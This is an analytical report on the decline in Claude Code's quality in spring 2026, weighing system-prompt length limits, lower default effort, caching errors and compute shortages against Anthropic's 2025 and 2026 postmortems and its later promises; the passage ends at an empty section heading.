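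Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* lists the prompt text extracted from each release. The April 17 list, from when the limit was in force, includes a 16-token instruction to be short and concise. It also has a 297-token section on communication style, with instructions to give brief updates during tool use and concise summaries at the end. Two months after Anthropic removed the limit, Piebald still listed both with the same token counts.

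The Reddit user was therefore right that instructions to be brief remained, which is consistent with Anthropic's announcement that it had removed only the numerical limit. The April list has no separate entry for the limit, so the lists can't directly confirm its removal. The limit probably wasn't in either section, since removing it would have changed the token count.

A line in the program may also never reach the model, because Claude Code adds many parts of the prompt only in certain settings. *Inside Claude Code* (Jamie, 2026) reconstructs a full prompt that asks for "short and concise" responses. Jamie posted it in May, but its wording closely matches the code that leaked in March, so it is poor evidence of the prompt users had after April 20. Zechner (2025) described a more direct method, which records every request Claude Code sends, including the system prompt. Recordings from before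 and after April 20 would show what changed.

The Reddit user also wrote a hook that runs before the model writes or edits a file or starts a subagent. It was meant to counter five habits, including failing to reread source material. The user blamed these habits partly on the prompt and partly on the model's training. InfoQ reports that output improved and takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis of the length limit, but the improvement doesn't support it, because the user was working around instructions that remained after the limit was gone. The hook also targeted all five habits at once, and InfoQ gives no measurements.

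Some users may have kept their own length limits. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* presents the staff limits as a way to save tokens, then gives a sample set of "Output Rules". If a developer copied rules like these into a CLAUDE.md file, Anthropic's update would not have removed them.

### Benchmarks from an older prompt

A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ said it "feels deceptive" to change the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. The commenter wanted Anthropic to at least tell users about such changes.

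The objection is strongest for scores measured in Claude Code itself. If the limit lowered scores on some benchmark by three points, an Opus 4.6 score from April 15 would have been three points too high for the product people used on April 16, even though the model was the same. Scores from a separate harness with its own prompt would not have changed.

Such scores can go out of date quickly. Piebald's list grew from 157 versions of Claude Code on April 17 to 216 on June 22. Some of the new versions may not have changed the prompt, but a benchmark result without a version number is hard to interpret even a few weeks later. A notice of each prompt change would at least let users know when an old score might no longer apply.

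## Whether scarce computing capacity drove the changes

Many users suspected that Claude Code got worse because Anthropic was short of computing capacity, the chips and electricity it needs to run its models. This suspicion combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic served a weaker model when its servers were busy | Scores on the same tasks, sent straight to the API at busy and quiet hours |
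| Anthropic chose cheaper settings because capacity was short | Internal records of the decisions, and whether the old settings returned only once capacity had grown |
| The shortage made efficiency work urgent, so errors became likelier | The number of efficiency changes, the time spent reviewing them and how often they failed, before and during the shortage |

Outsiders could run the API comparison themselves, but they can judge the other two claims only from dates, public statements and how Anthropic treated different groups of customers.

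### How short Anthropic was

Anthropic admits that it was short of capacity. It told Fortune that its infrastructure "has been stretched", particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the shortage in May by saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*).

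Usage grew about threefold in the quarter, not 80-fold as the headline suggested, because 80 was an annualized rate, which works out to 80^(1/4) per quarter. That roughly fits the company's revenue, which rose from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April. If growth was smooth and Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth covered a year, it had prepared for usage to grow about 1.8 times in the quarter, and demand at the end of March was about 1.7 times what it had prepared for.

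On April 20, when it announced a deal for more capacity from Amazon, Anthropic wrote that consumer growth had "impacted reliability and performance" for Free, Pro, Max and Team users. The passage is about infrastructure, so "performance" more likely means speed, but Anthropic didn't specify, and someone who believes that it served a weaker model could take the word to mean the quality of the answers. Three days later, Anthropic attributed the quality complaints entirely to product changes.

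OpenAI, which sells the competing coding agent Codex, described the shortage in harsher terms. Its revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough capacity, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan attributes the phrase "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" to the same memo, but *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) quotes it from a memo OpenAI sent to investors. In the investor memo, OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4.

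Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, so OpenAI had a strong interest in making the gap look decisive. Its figure for Anthropic's capacity is also a guess. Even if the guess is right, Anthropic had nearly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity that year, and OpenAI had 900 million weekly ChatGPT users to serve. The memo doesn't show which company had less capacity relative to its demand.

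### How Anthropic rationed use

The measures Anthropic announced limited how much people could use Claude. On March 26 Thariq Shihipar posted that Free, Pro and Max users would go through their five-hour limits faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. VentureBeat quotes his reason, "To manage growing demand for Claude", and his estimate that about 7% of users would hit session limits they wouldn't have hit before. Anthropic said the change didn't affect Team and Enterprise customers and that it wasn't adjusting limits for individual users.

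Those hours make up 30 of the 168 in a week. Weekly limits stayed the same, so a subscriber who moved heavy work to the evening lost nothing. Limiting use at those hours is a sensible way to spread demand if the shortage is worst then. Subscribers who hit the limit have to wait, but the answers they get before then are no worse.

Anthropic also tried restricting who could get Claude Code. On April 22, *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic's pricing page no longer included it in the $20 Pro plan. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said this was a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and didn't affect existing subscribers. Willison doubted the figure because everyone he talked to saw the new page. Anthropic restored the page within hours, and Avasare said changing it for everyone had been a mistake, but the test itself may have continued.

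Willison's explanation was that Anthropic wanted more revenue. Nolan reported Avasare as saying that usage had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans. That is consistent with either a shortage of computing capacity or a plan that had become unprofitable. In a reply that also promoted the product, the head of engineering for Codex said OpenAI had "the compute and efficient models" to keep its tool on cheap plans.

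Anthropic moved large companies to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple the bill for heavy users. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) attributes this change and the strict limits to Anthropic's struggle to meet developers' needs. But companies also commonly charge by usage to stop losing money on their heaviest users.

The limited release of Mythos, a larger model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, is also ambiguous evidence of a capacity shortage. Anthropic said it was holding the model back because of its hacking ability. Nolan reports that some people suspected a lack of capacity, since Mythos costs more to run. Both reasons may have applied, but neither implies that Anthropic made Opus worse. Some users thought it had done so to free servers for Mythos, but Anthropic denied this to Axios.

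### A weaker model at busy hours

There is little evidence that Anthropic served a weaker model when demand was high. The best-known argument that it did relies on daily swings in benvanik's estimates of thinking, but those swings depended on an hour with only 13 thinking blocks. Some people who had chosen max effort also complained. One of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, called Claude Code "extremely sloppy" in a post that Nolan quotes. The lower default effort can't explain his complaint. A weaker model could, but so could the caching error, which was active for much of the two weeks he was describing.

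The complaint that Claude Code passed work to the smaller Haiku model fits the claim most closely, but nobody has shown that Haiku's share of the work rose when the servers were busy.

A direct test would cost only roughly $2,000, at MarginLab's January cost of $2 to $3 a task. By the formula used earlier for benchmarks, a tester would need about 390 tasks at busy hours and 390 at quiet ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 56% to 46%. Detecting a fall of three points would take thousands of tasks, as before.

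The tester would have to use the API directly so that changes in the harness didn't affect the result. But Anthropic could in principle serve subscribers differently from API customers, so finding no decline through the API wouldn't fully rule one out for subscribers. They would still have to rely on Anthropic's statement that its inference layer was unaffected.

### The dispute over cache duration

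In GitHub issue 46829, a user analysed nearly 120,000 API calls from the session logs of two machines and concluded that in early March Claude Code had begun keeping text in the prompt cache for five minutes instead of an hour, and that subscribers were reaching their limits sooner as a result. recca0120 (2026), in *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs*, found a shift on the same day, March 6, in another set of logs. The share of subagent caching that used the one-hour duration dropped from 100% to 74%, then swung between 6% and 97% over the following month.

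Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed the change on GitHub and said it was intentional. He denied that it was a regression, arguing that storing text for an hour costs more and saves money only if Claude Code reuses the text often enough. The table uses Opus 4.6 prices to check his argument. It shows the cost of caching a million tokens and of reading or rewriting them after each pause of between five minutes and an hour, leaving out costs that are the same in both cases.

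| Pauses of 5 to 60 minutes | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.25 | $10.00 |
| One | $12.50 | $10.50 |
| Two | $18.75 | $11.00 |

Subagents usually do one job and stop, so the five-minute cache saves more than a third on them. The one-hour cache is better for a developer who pauses to read the code or attend a meeting. If each conversation had at most one such pause, the one-hour cache would save money overall only if at least 65% of conversations had one. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, similarly told Artemonim in *Long cache TTL for Claude models* that it had tried longer caching for Claude but saved nothing on average because of the cost of cache writes.

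Sumner's argument is therefore convincing for subagents, where recca0120 found the shift, but less so for main conversations. Boris Cherny added that Anthropic was testing rules for which requests get the longer cache, which may explain the swings. He also said that turning off telemetry, the reporting of usage data to Anthropic, disabled these experiments and could return users to the five-minute cache. People who turned it off for privacy probably would not expect to reach their usage limit sooner as a result. Cherny promised settings to control the cache duration, and Anthropic now documents how to extend it.

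Cache duration affects capacity because stored text takes up memory. One commenter replying to 6keZbCECT2uB estimated 10 to 20 gigabytes per session. A shorter cache saves memory but may use more processing, because the servers must reprocess text more often when it expires sooner. It is hard to say whether the change was a response to the shortage without knowing whether Anthropic lacked memory or processing power. The change couldn't have made the answers worse, because the model receives the same text either way.

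### What the denials cover

Anthropic's denials address different claims. On April 11, Shihipar wrote that the company doesn't "degrade" its models to better serve demand, which responds to the claim that users got a weaker model under heavy load. Anthropic also told Axios that the change in default effort had nothing to do with limited computing capacity. That denial is the most relevant to the claim that Anthropic switched to settings that use less computing capacity.

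In the postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Its September 2025 denial, which Willison (2025) quotes, had added "as a result of demand or other factors". Omitting that phrase doesn't weaken the denial, since the shorter sentence covers intentional degradation for any reason.

Taken literally, though, the sentence is hard to reconcile with the March 4 decision to make medium effort the default, because Anthropic's own tests had found slightly lower intelligence at that setting. It is still true if "models" means the weights and the servers that run them, neither of which changed. It is also true if "degrade" means making the product worse overall, because Anthropic thought faster answers and usage limits that lasted longer were worth the loss.

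Anthropic probably meant "models" in the narrower sense, since the same sentence in the postmortem also mentions the API and the inference layer. But subscribers care about the answers Claude Code gives. Some of those answers were worse in March because of a deliberate choice, and the denial doesn't rule out another such choice.

### The lower default as a saving

Of the three changes, the lower default effort level could have saved the most computation. According to SitePoint's figures for Opus 5, medium effort uses about half the computation of high. If Opus 4.6 was similar, the saving would have been very useful to a company facing 1.7 times the expected demand. The staff version of the length limit cut output tokens by only about 1.2%.

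All three changes reduced the number of tokens, but part of this pattern comes from how Anthropic compiled the list. It was looking for changes that had made Claude Code worse, and changes that reduce computation are more likely to do that than changes that increase it. Such a list would consist mostly of reductions even if Anthropic had also made many changes that increased computation.

The lower default also seems to have applied to customers who pay per token. Anthropic earns less from them when the model writes less, so it can't have lowered the default only to save money on flat-fee subscribers. It might still have wanted to free capacity for other customers.

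Anthropic restored high effort to Team subscribers 15 days before Pro and Max subscribers, though Team plans have usage limits too. Pro and Max were also the two paid plans whose limits it had tightened at peak hours, so both times it favoured organisations over individuals, as a company short of capacity might well do. But Shihipar had said that Pro users were particularly likely to hit the new limits, and high effort would have made them hit those limits sooner, so Anthropic may have delayed partly for their benefit.

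The shortage of computing capacity could also have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's decision to lower the default effort level to medium, even if nobody there did so to free up servers. According to Nolan, Cherny said the company lowered the default after users complained that Claude consumed too many tokens. Subscribers mind this mainly because their usage is limited, and the limits are tighter when capacity is short.

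### Latency or cost

A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic cleared old thinking from idle sessions to cut its own costs, and that "latency" was "a convenient excuse". The postmortem's summary does give latency as the only reason, but Anthropic was open about cost elsewhere. Further down, it writes that it wanted to reduce "users' cost of resuming that session", and Cherny's explanation on Hacker News was almost entirely about token costs.

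"Users' cost" is slightly flattering to Anthropic, because every token that misses the cache also takes up its servers. Clearing old thinking makes the first answer faster, uses less of the subscriber's limit and saves Anthropic computation. The design would have been the same whichever of these benefits the company cared about most.

The likely size of the saving suggests that speed wasn't the main reason. If thinking makes up a tenth of a session, as in the earlier example, few users would notice a wait of 18 seconds instead of 20, but saving a tenth of the processing for every stale session could matter to Anthropic. However, thinking may make up much more than a tenth of some sessions. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how much waiting time and computation it expected the change to save.

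### Whether the shortage led to errors

The strongest support for a link between the shortage and the caching error is that Anthropic announced the peak-hour limits and shipped the faulty change on the same day, March 26. Shihipar said that day that the company had achieved "efficiency wins" to offset some of the new limits' impact, and Anthropic described the caching change as an "efficiency improvement" in its postmortem. The change may have been one of those wins, though Anthropic hasn't said so.

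Even if it was, the team may not have rushed it. The change went through several reviews and several kinds of tests, and the team had already tried giving advice and showing tips. A shortage can also cause more errors just by leading to more changes. If each efficiency change has a 5% chance of a serious fault, a team that ships four of them has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and a team that ships ten has a 40% chance.

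Version numbers give a rough idea of the pace of releases. Claude Code went from 2.1.68 on March 4 to 2.1.116 on April 20, or 48 numbers in 47 days. dsebastien's *Claude Code Prompt Caching* links version 2.1.299 to a feature from October 14, which would make another 183 numbers in 177 days. The pace was about one a day in both periods, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have been releasing unusually fast in spring. Version numbers don't measure how much of the work was aimed at efficiency, which is what the claim is about.

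### What changed when capacity arrived

If the shortage had caused the lower default, Anthropic should have restored high effort when it got more capacity. It did so earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Tighter five-hour limits at peak hours |
| April 7 to 22 | Default effort goes back up in stages |
| May 6 | Deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre; five-hour limits double and the peak-hour reduction ends |
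| May 13 | Weekly limits for Claude Code rise by 50%, temporarily |
| August 18 | Anthropic extends the increase and warns that capacity may be tight |
| September 14 | A permanent increase of 25% replaces the temporary 50% |

Usage limits followed capacity closely. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the higher limits to the SpaceX deal and other recent ones. The SpaceX data centre gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. But Anthropic had already raised effort while the peak-hour limits were still in force, going past high to xhigh for Opus 4.7 users. This timing is the best evidence against the claim that Anthropic cut effort because it lacked capacity.

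The evidence isn't conclusive. Anthropic was losing customers over the complaints and may have raised the default effort level despite the shortage. Some of Amazon's new chips were due in the second quarter, so a few may have been running by late April. Usage limits also mean that higher effort takes less extra capacity than it appears to. A subscriber who already uses up the whole weekly limit can't consume more at high effort and gets fewer tasks done instead. Only subscribers with room to spare use more capacity.

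The later changes to weekly limits show that the shortage had eased but not ended. In July, Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) listed August 19 as the end of the temporary increase, which had already been extended. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the August extension was the fourth, and that the company said it hoped to make the increase permanent but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks.

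Anthropic kept only half of the increase in weekly limits. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported this as a rise, while Reece (2026) called it "actually bad news". Both descriptions are fair, because the new limit was 25% above the standard one but 17% below what subscribers had just before the change. Anthropic stated the 17% cut in its announcement.

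Anthropic also kept trimming idle sessions. Since October 14, Claude Code has by default replaced the conversation in long idle sessions with a summary just before the one-hour cache expires. Users can turn this off. dsebastien lists an earlier request on GitHub for such a feature. At Opus 4.6 prices, reading a 900,000-token session from the cache and writing a 10,000-token summary would cost about $0.70. Resuming from the summary would then cost about $0.10, compared with $9.00 for the full session. This would save money even if only one user in twelve came back.

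These savings are large enough to appeal even to a company with plenty of capacity. The similar change in March may therefore have been ordinary cost-cutting that Anthropic would have tried eventually, though the surge in demand could have led it to do so earlier.

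## The September 2025 postmortem compared

Seven months before the Claude Code postmortem, Anthropic had explained an earlier wave of complaints about Claude. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), dated September 17, traces a decline in August and early September to three faults in the inference layer.

Anthropic ran its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sold access through its own API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It wanted the same quality everywhere, so it had to check every change on every platform. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that developers discussing the postmortem stressed how difficult this is.

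### Requests sent to the wrong servers

On August 5, some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model were mistakenly sent to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. They got worse answers there, though the postmortem doesn't explain why. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

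About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many more because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too.

Sticky routing makes the 0.8% figure hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people send 100 requests each, and 80 of the 10,000 go wrong. If the errors fell at random, about 55 people would get at least one bad answer, and most would get only one. If the routing stuck for a whole session, a single user could get all 80 and the other 99 would get none.

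The share varied even more by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or four requests in a million, on Vertex AI. Developers could therefore have accurately reported no decline on Vertex AI and a bad one on Anthropic's own API.

### A faulty setting on the TPUs

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to its TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It didn't affect the cloud services.

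The dates for Opus 4.1 match a notice that Anthropic posted at the time. According to IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), which copies the notice, users might have seen lower intelligence, malformed responses or trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. If this was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from the Opus models five days earlier than from Sonnet 4. The company may not have realised at first that one setting caused the problems in both.

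A program can easily find stray Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### A compiler fault in choosing the next token

The remaining fault, the hardest to diagnose, was in the step that picks each token. The servers pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes. To avoid nonsense, they use top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. At a setting called temperature zero, the servers take the most likely token.

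Both methods require the servers to find the highest probabilities. This is slow on TPUs because Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips, so the probabilities end up on different chips. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster operation that finds most of the k highest values without fully sorting the list. The documentation for JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, gives such an operation a default target of 95% of the true top values. Such methods usually divide the list into groups and keep the highest value in each. They can miss a value that shares a group with a higher one, but they should never miss the highest value in the list. Anthropic expected any errors to affect the least likely tokens, where they would do no harm.

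Numerical precision caused a separate problem. Anthropic's models computed the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that handles these calculations works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven. By default, XLA, the compiler that turns a program into instructions for the chip, could run some steps in 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps could produce different results for which token was the most likely.

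An invented example shows how a token can disappear this way. In 32 bits, token A has a probability of 0.4012 and token B has 0.4004. Around 0.4, bf16 can only represent values about 0.002 apart, so it stores both as 0.4004. One step works in 32 bits and finds that the highest probability is 0.4012. The next step searches the 16-bit list for tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012 and finds none, so it drops A.

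Anthropic first saw the symptom in December 2024, when its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the mismatch in precision and rewrote the sampling code to remove that mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. The postmortem dates this release to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another.

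The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k itself. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so turning one on to look for the fault might make it disappear. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

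Anthropic rolled back the release for the small model Haiku 3.5 on September 4, and for the older Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing that user reports about that model matched the fault. It never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the release there as a precaution.

Anthropic's lasting fix was to use exact top-k, which it found was no longer as slow as before, and to run more of the calculation in 32 bits. "Model quality is non-negotiable, so we accepted the minor efficiency impact," it wrote. Less than six months later, it made medium effort the default in Claude Code, accepting slightly lower intelligence in exchange for speed. The decisions are compatible because dropping the best token is clearly a bug, while there is no single correct amount of thinking. Still, customers who read that statement in September had reason to expect a different choice in March.

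### The two cases side by side

| | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at fault | Inference layer | Harness |
| Products affected | Anthropic's API and everything built on it, with small effects on Bedrock and Vertex AI | Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork |
| Deliberate or not | Three unintended faults | Two deliberate changes and one coding error |
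| Time from each change to its fix | Routing: 30 days; TPU setting: 3 to 8; compiler fault: 10 to 18 | Default effort: 34 to 49 days; caching error: 15; length instruction: 4 |
| First change to postmortem | 43 days | 50 days |
| Why evaluations missed it | Noisy tests, and a model that often recovers from a single mistake | Too narrow a set of tests for the length instruction; no stale sessions for the caching error |
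| Published scale | Shares of requests and users for the routing fault | None |

Which customers were exposed depended on the layer at fault. A company that called the API from its own software was exposed to the 2025 faults but not to those of 2026. A company that ran Claude Code through Vertex AI almost entirely avoided the 2025 faults, but the release notes imply that it was on medium effort in March 2026.

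LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, described the 2026 changes as "a string of engineering missteps", but the phrase suits the 2025 faults better. Nobody at Anthropic had meant to send short requests to long-context servers or to drop the most likely token, so once engineers found those faults, there was no argument about whether to fix them. The lower default effort in 2026 was working as designed. In that case, Anthropic's evaluations had detected the loss in quality, and the company had to decide that the design was wrong.

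The two investigations also went at different speeds. In 2025 the complaints started in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It removed the TPU setting and fixed the routing within about a week. In 2026 Anthropic started investigating in early March, soon after the first change, but didn't begin reversing that change until April 7. Part of the delay came from Anthropic needing to be persuaded to reverse it, since the company already knew it had lowered the default. The caching error is a fairer comparison with 2025, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

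In both years Anthropic wrote that early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback because several overlapping problems had each affected different users. In 2025 its privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about.

User reports were therefore important to both investigations. In 2025 Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults, and their complaints led it to the problem with Opus 3. In 2026 it went further, writing that people who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". This was also an admission that the company's own monitoring had not been enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* had found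 a similar admission in the 2025 postmortem, that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

Both times, Anthropic also declared problems resolved a little early. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on September 9, 2025, that the company had fixed the routing fault and the fault that affected Haiku 3.5. Three days later, Anthropic found that the Haiku fault also affected Opus 3. According to the postmortem, the routing repair was not finished until September 16 on Anthropic's own platform and September 18 on Bedrock. The same status entry referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, although the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

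The leftover problems were probably small for most users, as was the two-day gap in April 2026 before Pro and Max subscribers got high effort back. Still, they make it easier to understand the user Fortune quoted after the 2026 postmortem, who appreciated it but wrote, "I don't trust that all issues have been resolved."

### What the promises of 2025 could have caught

Anthropic promised three improvements in September 2025: more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the production systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints. It designed them for faults in the inference layer, so unsurprisingly they did little about the harness problems six months later, though each could have helped with some part of them.

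The new evaluations were meant to distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably. Of the three changes, they had the best chance of catching the length instruction, because a broader set of evaluations did catch it in April, after the release. Either Anthropic hadn't applied its more sensitive tests to changes in the system prompt, or those tests didn't cover the kind of work that suffered. A more sensitive evaluation could have given a better estimate of the loss from the lower default, and perhaps led to a different decision. It could not have found the caching error without testing stale sessions.

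Whether the continuous checks could have caught the three changes depends on what counts as a production system. If Anthropic only sent requests directly to its servers, the checks would have missed all three, because the servers were working properly. If it tested Claude Code as subscribers received it, with the default settings and the public system prompt, it would have noticed the lower default at once. It might also have noticed the effect of the length instruction, though four days is a short time to measure a 3% drop.

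Some indirect evidence suggests that the checks were useful. In the 2026 postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it could "immediately confirm" that the API and the inference layer were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had needed weeks to work out what was wrong with them. Continuous testing of the servers would explain the difference, although the company doesn't say how it confirmed this. If so, Anthropic had kept its promise and protected the layer that failed in 2025.

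Better debugging tools could have helped Anthropic end two of the three changes sooner, though they could not have prevented any of them. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that it had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29 that year, it didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change. In March 2026, it would have helped to sort complaints by effort level and by whether the session had been idle for an hour. Cherny looked up one user's effort level in April, but it is unknown whether anyone did so across all the complaints.

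By then, OpenAI had published an example of a broader search. In autumn 2025, users complained that its coding agent Codex had become worse around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation. The team tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, along with two months of prompt changes, against the production servers. It moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as the public. To see whether any group of users was faring worse, it also trained models to predict who would keep using Codex, based on features such as program version, time of day, hardware and subscription plan.

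Anthropic could have used the same methods on Claude Code. The prompt tests might have caught the length instruction. A model of who stopped using the product might have pointed to the other two changes if it included effort level and idle time. Moving staff to the public version would have helped less with the caching error, because most terminal sessions in the public version hid it too.

### The wording of the denials

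In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never made its models worse because of "demand, time of day, or server load". In the 2026 postmortem, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, leaving out the three reasons and adding a qualifier about intent. Someone comparing only the two postmortems might suspect that the company had retreated to a more careful claim.

The status log makes this less likely. Anthropic wrote the log's "demand or other factors" denial, quoted earlier, eight days before the first postmortem, and it already contained the word "intentionally". The 2026 wording is close to that denial, so the company probably reused a standard phrase rather than drafting a new one with medium effort in mind.

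Deliberately serving a weaker model at busy hours would contradict both versions, but deliberately reducing quality to make answers faster would not contradict the 2025 sentence, because speed isn't one of the three reasons it lists. Anthropic said it lowered the default effort to make answers faster, so the 2025 wording would have been easier to defend in April 2026 than the wording the company used.

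Conversely, an accident that makes answers worse under heavy load is compatible with the 2026 sentence, since nobody intends it, but would contradict the 2025 one if "reduce" includes reducing by mistake. Such an accident is realistic because the compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and servers commonly process more requests together when they are busy. The fault could therefore have been more frequent at some hours than at others. Anthropic hasn't reported whether it was, but a user who noticed a daily pattern in August 2025 may not have imagined it.

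The Chinese company Zhipu has described faults of this kind in its own service. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises a technical post in which the company discussed the garbled text, repetition and rare characters that users of its GLM-5 models had met in complex coding-agent tasks under high load. Anthropic evidently meant its 2025 sentence to describe its decisions, because it went on to blame the problems on bugs alone. Users who suspect that the model gets worse at busy times often mean that its answers get worse, and neither denial settles whether they do.

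### How far two cases show a pattern

Two postmortems in seven months are very weak evidence of how often Claude gets worse, even though they look like a pattern because each described three overlapping causes that evaluations had missed. If serious incidents happen at random, two in about nine months is compatible with a rate anywhere from one every three years to nearly one a month. Even that range is biased upwards, because the nine months begin with one incident and end with the other.

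The count may also be too low. The public explanation for the two-day harness fault of January 2026 was a reply in a forum discussion. Outsiders cannot know how many other short faults got no explanation.

Each investigation found several causes, but this is less significant than it seems. Anthropic changes its software constantly, so a team that searches hard after any wave of complaints will probably find something wrong, whether or not it caused the complaints. OpenAI's investigation of Codex similarly found several problems but no single large fault. Results were slightly worse on some older hardware, which the team removed, and accuracy was lower in sessions where Codex had summarised its own history several times. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo concluded that a combination of such problems and changes in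 how people used Codex explained the complaints, which is plausible but hard to test.

A thorough search can also miss a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes one that OpenAI shipped on October 1, 2025, in a security step that ran before the program itself started. By his account, the October investigation missed it even though the faulty version, 0.43, was in the range the team had tested. He reported the cause, with a reproduction and benchmarks, on January 8, 2026. His account favours him, but it links to OpenAI's release notes and to the code change that fixed the fault.

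Anthropic did not publish data in 2025 or 2026 on how complaints changed after each fix. It would need such data, preferably with separate figures for affected and unaffected users, to show that the causes it named explain the complaints. The 2025 figures for misrouted requests came closest, because they at least let readers judge whether the fault was large enough to matter.

Comparisons between companies are unreliable for a related reason. A competitor with the same number of faults but no postmortems would have a cleaner public record. Few AI companies publish accounts as detailed as these, and Anthropic noted in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much about its infrastructure either. Willison (2025) wrote that Anthropic had "a very bad month" for reliability but was glad that it had explained the faults in such detail.

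## What Anthropic promised and what has happened since

Anthropic's April postmortem ended with a list of promises. Most concern internal work, so outsiders can check only a few. There is no clear evidence that Anthropic has broken any of them, but little direct evidence that it has kept them.

| Promise | Failure it was meant to prevent | Can outsiders check? | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
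| More staff use the exact public build | Staff didn't notice the caching error | No | None |
| Broad evaluations for each model at every system prompt change | The length instruction passed a narrower set of tests | No | None for the evaluations themselves |
| Continued ablations of the system prompt | Nobody had measured what that line did alongside the others | No | Indirect evidence that it was kept |
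| Changes meant for one model go only to that model | A limit written for Opus 4.7 also applied to older models | Yes, by recording requests | Some evidence that it was kept |
| Trial periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for changes that could lower intelligence | Anthropic underestimated the harm from the lower default and the length instruction | Partly | Kept for gradual rollouts in general; none for the rest |
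| Code Review reads additional repositories, and customers get the improved version | Reviewers missed the caching error | Yes, by customers | None for the added repositories |
| The @ClaudeDevs account on X and threads on GitHub explain product decisions | Users learned of changes late or not at all | Yes | Account in use by late April; none for the threads |

Anthropic did not promise to test sessions left idle for more than an hour, although only those sessions triggered the caching error. Having more staff use the public build is a weak substitute, since the error was mostly hidden in that build. The company also did not promise to announce every change to the system prompt, though such announcements would have helped users connect a drop in quality with a new instruction.

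### Criticism of Anthropic's replies

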